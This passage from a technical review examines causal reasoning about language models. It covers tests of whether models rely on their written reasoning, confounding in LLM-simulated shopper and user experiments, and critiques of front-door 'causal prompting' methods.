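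CMI = max(0, D_reasoning − D_placebo) / (D_reasoning + D_placebo)

and they set it to zero when both falls are tiny. If the reasoning change lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the placebo lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Without the placebo, the whole 0.6 would have looked like an effect of the reasoning.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for Phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but was not specifically trained for reasoning.

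A value near zero doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning. An early layer may copy a result from the reasoning tokens to the position where the model will write its answer. Changing the reasoning tokens in a later layer then has no effect, even though the answer depends on them. Averaging over all layers can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few.

### Why one step rarely matters

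Nikankin and colleagues attribute the weak effects of single steps to redundancy. In one example, a boy needs $500 for a bicycle, has $100 and earns $16 a week. The model's reasoning contains many mentions of the missing $400 and repeated checks that 16 × 25 = 400. Deleting one of these sentences leaves the others, and the model can also recalculate the amount from the question.

Suppose a model's reasoning contains steps A and B, and either one is enough for it to answer correctly. Deleting one step doesn't change the answer, but deleting both causes an error. An analyst who tested only one step at a time would wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

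*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to correct for this. It argues that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. Removing a step changed a MiniMax model's answer about 37% of the time, so the paper infers that the model had about three routes. For DeepSeek-R1 on school maths problems, the figure was 91%, which would mean a single route. But if each of the three routes were sufficient on its own, breaking one would never change the answer. The inference works only if the model picks one route at random and can't switch to another. The paper also warns that the estimate is biased if a model detects the missing step and compensates.

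Removing many steps together is more informative. Nikankin and colleagues first found the shortest opening part of each trace that was enough for a correct answer in at least four out of five tries. They then removed steps from it one after another, as long as the remaining text still met this threshold and was something the model might plausibly write. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were left, depending on the model and dataset. Removing any one of these would have broken at least one of the two conditions.

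The order of removal partly determines which steps survive. If steps A and B are interchangeable, the one removed first looks redundant and the other looks necessary. Removing steps in random order left 22% to 33% of them, almost as few as removing them in an order based on the model's activations. Averaging over many orders, as in Shapley values, would divide the credit between A and B.

The reasoning as a whole had a large effect. Among the problems for which the models finished their reasoning, 64% to 79% were ones they solved with it but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. Changing a single step rarely mattered for these same models and datasets.

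### Solving problems without visible reasoning

The same data show that when Nikankin and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without reasoning, the models were correct at least twice in five tries on 8% to 16% of the problems from maths competitions and on 17% to 28% of those from MATH-500, another set of maths problems.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured how much of a correct reasoning trace can be cut from the end without changing the answer. It tested four reasoning models on school maths and MATH-500 by stopping their thinking early and making them answer. On average, the models could do without more than 60% of the steps in every combination of model and dataset, and more than 90% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step.

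This seems to conflict with the study by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models needed 34% to 64% of their reasoning on average. But that study excluded problems the models could solve immediately and steps that gave away the answer. The test in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* also understates the need for reasoning if the model can still write out calculations in its final answer.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer after each reasoning step and found the earliest trial answer that matched the final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. A developer can't just cut those tokens, because identifying that point requires knowing the final answer. An early match may also be a lucky guess that the model would have abandoned if a later check had failed.

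All these tests used open models that are now well behind the best ones, and stronger models can probably solve more of the same problems without written reasoning. Less of the reasoning can be removed on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH-500, the removable share in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* was between 46% and 85%. To find out whether a model depends on its visible reasoning, a developer therefore has to test it on problems as hard as those it will face in use.

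## Confounding carried over from training data

A company can also use a language model to predict how its customers would react to a price. It tells the model to act as a shopper, inserts a randomly chosen price into the prompt, and asks whether the shopper buys. Because the price is random, comparing the answers at two prices gives the price's effect on the model's output. But randomising the prompt does not identify the price's effect on the company's customers.

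Real shoppers have an income and a purchase history before the experiment begins, and a randomly assigned price can't change either. A simulated shopper exists only as text, and the price is part of that text. In the model's training data, high prices tend to occur with expensive shops and expensive competing products. The model may infer such details from the price, so its answers can resemble the real-world E[Y | price = p] instead of the E[Y | *do*(price = p)] that the company needs.

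### A price experiment with simulated shoppers

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They first had GPT-4o-mini fill in details that the prompt left open. As the stated price rose, so did the model's values for the price the shopper last paid, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. Today's price can't affect what someone paid last time, so the model must have been inferring the past price from today's.

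They then compared simulated purchases with a survey of 991 people, who answered the same kind of question at random prices. As the price rose, people became less willing to buy, but simulated purchases first rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded. The inferred details could explain this pattern, but the model may also be poor at predicting purchases for other reasons.

Stating the missing details in the prompt only partly solved the problem. When Gui and Toubia gave each simulated shopper an age, income and other demographic traits, the curve became more realistic. But when they also specified the price of a drink competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. A survey researcher can record a trait and adjust for it afterwards without drawing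 attention to it, but a trait stated in a prompt can affect the decision just by being mentioned.

In a further test on a panel of people with known traits, the mean absolute error in purchase probability was 0.225 when the prompt listed 14 demographic traits. The error fell to 0.097 when the prompt also stated how easily the person spends money. It then rose to 0.203 with 25 traits and was 0.193 with 30.

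Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price to $5 or that it happens to be $5. The same question can have different answers under these two readings, so no model can answer correctly for both if the researcher uses the same prompt. They therefore told the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large.

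The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning randomisation. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the human answers helped far more. On product groups left out of the fine-tuning, the error was 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the new one.

Simulated experiments can still be informative. Gui and Toubia cite a study of 70 US experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although the predictions were systematically too large. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, cites Gui and Toubia when it says that how well such experiments perform in realistic settings is an open question.

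### Separating response from population shift

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the same problem *user drift*. Two simulated users start with the same description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and receive different treatments. One talks to a health coach who discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other talks to a coach who speaks more generally. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model may write the first user as a serious athlete and the second as someone less active. The comparison is then between different people as well as different coaches.

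Invented satisfaction scores show how large the error can be:

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Score from serious athletes | 7 | 6 |
| Score from less active users | 5 | 4 |
| Share of athletes the model infers | 80% | 20% |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 4.4 |

Every kind of user prefers the technical coach by 1 point, but the observed difference is 2.2. Lin and colleagues separate the two parts with a set of averages. Let μ(a, b) be the mean outcome under treatment a for the population that the model infers under treatment b. Then:

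Observed effect = μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)

Response = ½[μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 1)] + ½[μ(1, 0) − μ(0, 0)]

Population shift = ½[μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½[μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

The observed effect is the sum of the response and the population shift. With the technical coach as treatment 1, μ(0, 1) is 5.6 and μ(1, 0) is 5.4, so the response is 1 and the shift is 1.2. If athletes were harder to please, scoring each coach 2 points lower than less active users do, the shift would be −1.2. The observed effect would then be −0.2, and the worse coach would appear better.

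For someone studying the model itself, the full 2.2 points is the correct effect of the prompt. The population shift is an error only if the simulated users stand in for people. Even without the shift, the estimate relies on the model's prediction of how users respond, which may differ from how people would respond.

### Testing for drift with negative controls

Nobody can compute the population shift directly, because the inferred traits are mostly unstated. Lin and colleagues therefore use *negative controls*, quantities the treatment cannot affect. For example, a conversation about exercise can't change a person's race, so if the simulated users report different races after talking to different coaches, the model has changed the population. A useful negative control must also be related to the traits that matter for the outcome, since otherwise those traits could shift without changing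 the control.

The size of the difference is the *total variation distance*, calculated separately for each description L:

TVD = ½ Σ_z | P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L) |

Here A is the treatment and Z is the negative control. If the reported party is Democratic in 60% of runs with one treatment and 45% with the other, and Republican in the rest, the distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

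Lin and colleagues note that chance alone makes this distance positive. They ran most models 30 times per description and treatment. With that many runs, the distance for a two-way trait whose true split is 50/50 in both groups would average about 0.10 even without drift. With the five runs they used for Gemini 3 Flash, it would average about 0.25. Randomly shuffling the treatment labels and recalculating the distance would give the right baseline for each trait.

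To reduce drift, they add traits to the description in repeated rounds:

1. Run each simulated user under both treatments. In separate branches of the conversation, ask about the outcome, the negative controls and some additional traits.
2. Average the distance over all users, and stop if it is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, pick one set of answers about the additional traits at random, giving both treatments equal weight.
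4. Add these answers to the user's description under both treatments and start again with a new conversation.

### What happened when the descriptions grew

Lin and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 100 simulated users, or ten for Gemini, and initially specified only age and sex. The experiments covered a survey and recommendations of books and films:

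| | Opinion survey | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | A statement for or against giving border security high priority | An assistant that presents a title favourably or unfavourably |
| Outcome | Priority given to reducing illegal immigration | Likelihood of reading or watching it, from 1 to 4 |
| Negative controls | Citizenship, party, ideology, race and five other policy priorities | Citizenship, party, ideology, race and whether the user had heard of the title |

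Before any traits were added, the negative controls differed substantially between treatments across models and datasets. The differences were especially large for Gemma-3-4B in the survey, but Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B showed very little difference for films. Lin and colleagues suggest that models better at inferring a person from context drift more. This fits the film results but not Gemma-3-4B's survey results.

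They added up to 26 traits, two at a time, starting with region, income, education and marital status, which are typical of the descriptions researchers use. In the survey, these four traits increased the distance for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Adding religion and religious attendance then reduced it for many models, and adding answers to 20 questions about the topic of the experiment reduced it further. For recommendations, the distance fell clearly for some models, such as Gemma-4-31B, but changed little for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

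Some of this reduction may be a statistical artefact, because a longer description can make a simulated user's answers vary less from run to run. This lowers the distance expected from chance even if the drift remains.

The estimated treatment effects also changed in the early rounds and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the first estimates, but they note that a stable estimate can still be biased. Another explanation is that some of the added traits are mediators. One survey question is about how the user perceives immigration's impact on the local economy, and one of the opening statements is that immigrants contribute to the economy. That statement could change a real person's answer to the question and, through it, their view on immigration policy. Fixing the answer under both treatments would remove part of the effect the researchers want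 to measure.

Some negative controls have a similar weakness. A statement about national security could affect how much priority a real person gives to terrorism, so a difference in that priority is not necessarily drift. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but in the book experiment the demographic controls hardly changed for some models even though the estimated effect changed.

The study did not compare its adjusted effects with those in people, so it shows that the simulated groups often became more alike, but not that the estimates became more accurate. Gui and Toubia did make a comparison with people, and found that the error rose again as the descriptions grew.

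### Treating pretraining as a hidden confounder

A separate group of papers argues that pretraining confounds the effect of a question on a model's answer. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a hidden variable U, for biases from the training data, with arrows to both the question X and the answer A. Because nobody can measure U, the backdoor formula can't be used, so the paper proposes *front-door adjustment*, which uses a mediator to estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. The mediator here is the model's written reasoning, R.

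Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, state the three conditions:

1. Every directed path from the question to the answer passes through the reasoning.
2. No backdoor path from the question to the reasoning is open.
3. The question blocks every backdoor path from the reasoning to the answer.

If they hold, the effect of setting the question to x is

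P(A | do(X = x)) = Σᵣ P(r | x) Σₓ′ P(A | r, x′) · P(x′)

The first factor is how often question x leads to reasoning r. The inner sum is the effect of that reasoning on the answer, averaged over all the questions x′ that could come before it.

### What is confounded once the question is set

When an experimenter chooses the question, nothing in the model's training influences that choice. The arrow from U to X disappears, and

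P(A | do(X = x)) = P(A | X = x)

Running the model repeatedly on the question estimates this probability directly. Training may well have given the model a bad habit, such as picking an answer because of an irrelevant phrase. But in a model with frozen weights, this habit is part of how the question affects the answer. The confounding was in the training data, where something else caused the phrase and the answer to occur together. An experimenter who wants to know how a model without the habit would answer is asking about a different model.

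The front-door conditions are also doubtful. The first fails if the model can get from the question to the answer without using its reasoning, as models often can. Suppose a model is asked for the capitals of France and Italy equally often, and each time it writes "Let me think" and then answers correctly. The reasoning is the same for both questions and has no effect, so the front-door formula averages over the two questions and gives "Paris" a probability of ½ for each. The estimated effect of the question is therefore zero, although the question completely determines the answer.

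Zhang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a model's answer may not follow from its reasoning. The conditions also require that U does not affect the reasoning, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues omit the arrow from U to the reasoning to simplify the graph, arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for assuming a single confounder. Errors in the last step are evidence that something biases the answer, but the same bias could still affect the earlier reasoning.

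Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, consider the standard criterion inapplicable because the question is fixed. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues also treat the question as a constant, and they drop the average over other questions. Without that average, the formula becomes

Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(A | r, x) = P(A | x)

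This is the model's ordinary answer probability, with no adjustment. For tasks with supporting documents E, both papers use a conditional version of the front-door formula, which allows E to affect the question and the reasoning. The same simplification reduces it to Σₑ P(A | x, e) · P(e), which adjusts for the documents but not for the hidden confounder that motivated the method.

### Better answers are not evidence of identification

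The methods used in practice are more complex than these simplified formulas. Zhang and colleagues sample many pieces of reasoning, group similar ones, and pick a representative of each group. They show the model worked examples with both right and wrong reasoning, have it improve each representative, and choose the answer by a vote weighted by group size. They keep the test question and change only the examples, so they do not average over other questions, which the formula requires.

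This procedure often gives better answers. Compared with majority voting, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH from 58.4% to 70.2% and Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.4% to 88.0%. The extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, since the method also did better than majority voting when both used the same amount of computation. But the worked examples and the chance to revise could improve the answers even if there was no hidden confounder.

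The reported results also use the best threshold for deciding which questions to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted every question, performance on language-understanding tasks dropped significantly. They explain that the right and wrong reasoning in the examples usually have opposite labels, which can lead the model to change a correct answer. The examples therefore affect the answers in ways unrelated to the front-door formula.

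Zhao and colleagues depart from the formula in another way. They score a piece of reasoning by how often the answer changes when they change the supporting documents, and use this score as P(A | r, x, e), which should be the probability of the answer. Their method still had the highest average accuracy with all three models they tested. With GPT-3.5, it gave exactly the right answer to 48.4% of questions, compared with 46.3% for Causal Prompting and 45.3% for majority voting.

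Getting more answers right can't validate these estimates, because a question's effect on a biased model includes the model's wrong answers. If the model answers "Rome" in 80% of runs and the correct answer is "Paris", an accurate estimate of P("Rome" | *do(X = x)*) is 80%. A method that selects "Paris" is more useful to the person asking, but it has not estimated that probability more accurately.

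*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) also compares reasoning before answering to front-door adjustment, but describes summing over a problem's hidden logical structure as intractable. Its method instead identifies the events in a text and intervenes on them during further training, which is closer to where the confounding arose.

A direct test of these methods would need a training bias of known size. Researchers could train one small model on film reviews in which a certain director's name appears mostly in positive reviews, and another on the same reviews with the directors' names shuffled at random. If a prompting method removes the bias, the first model's answers with the method should match the second model's answers without it.
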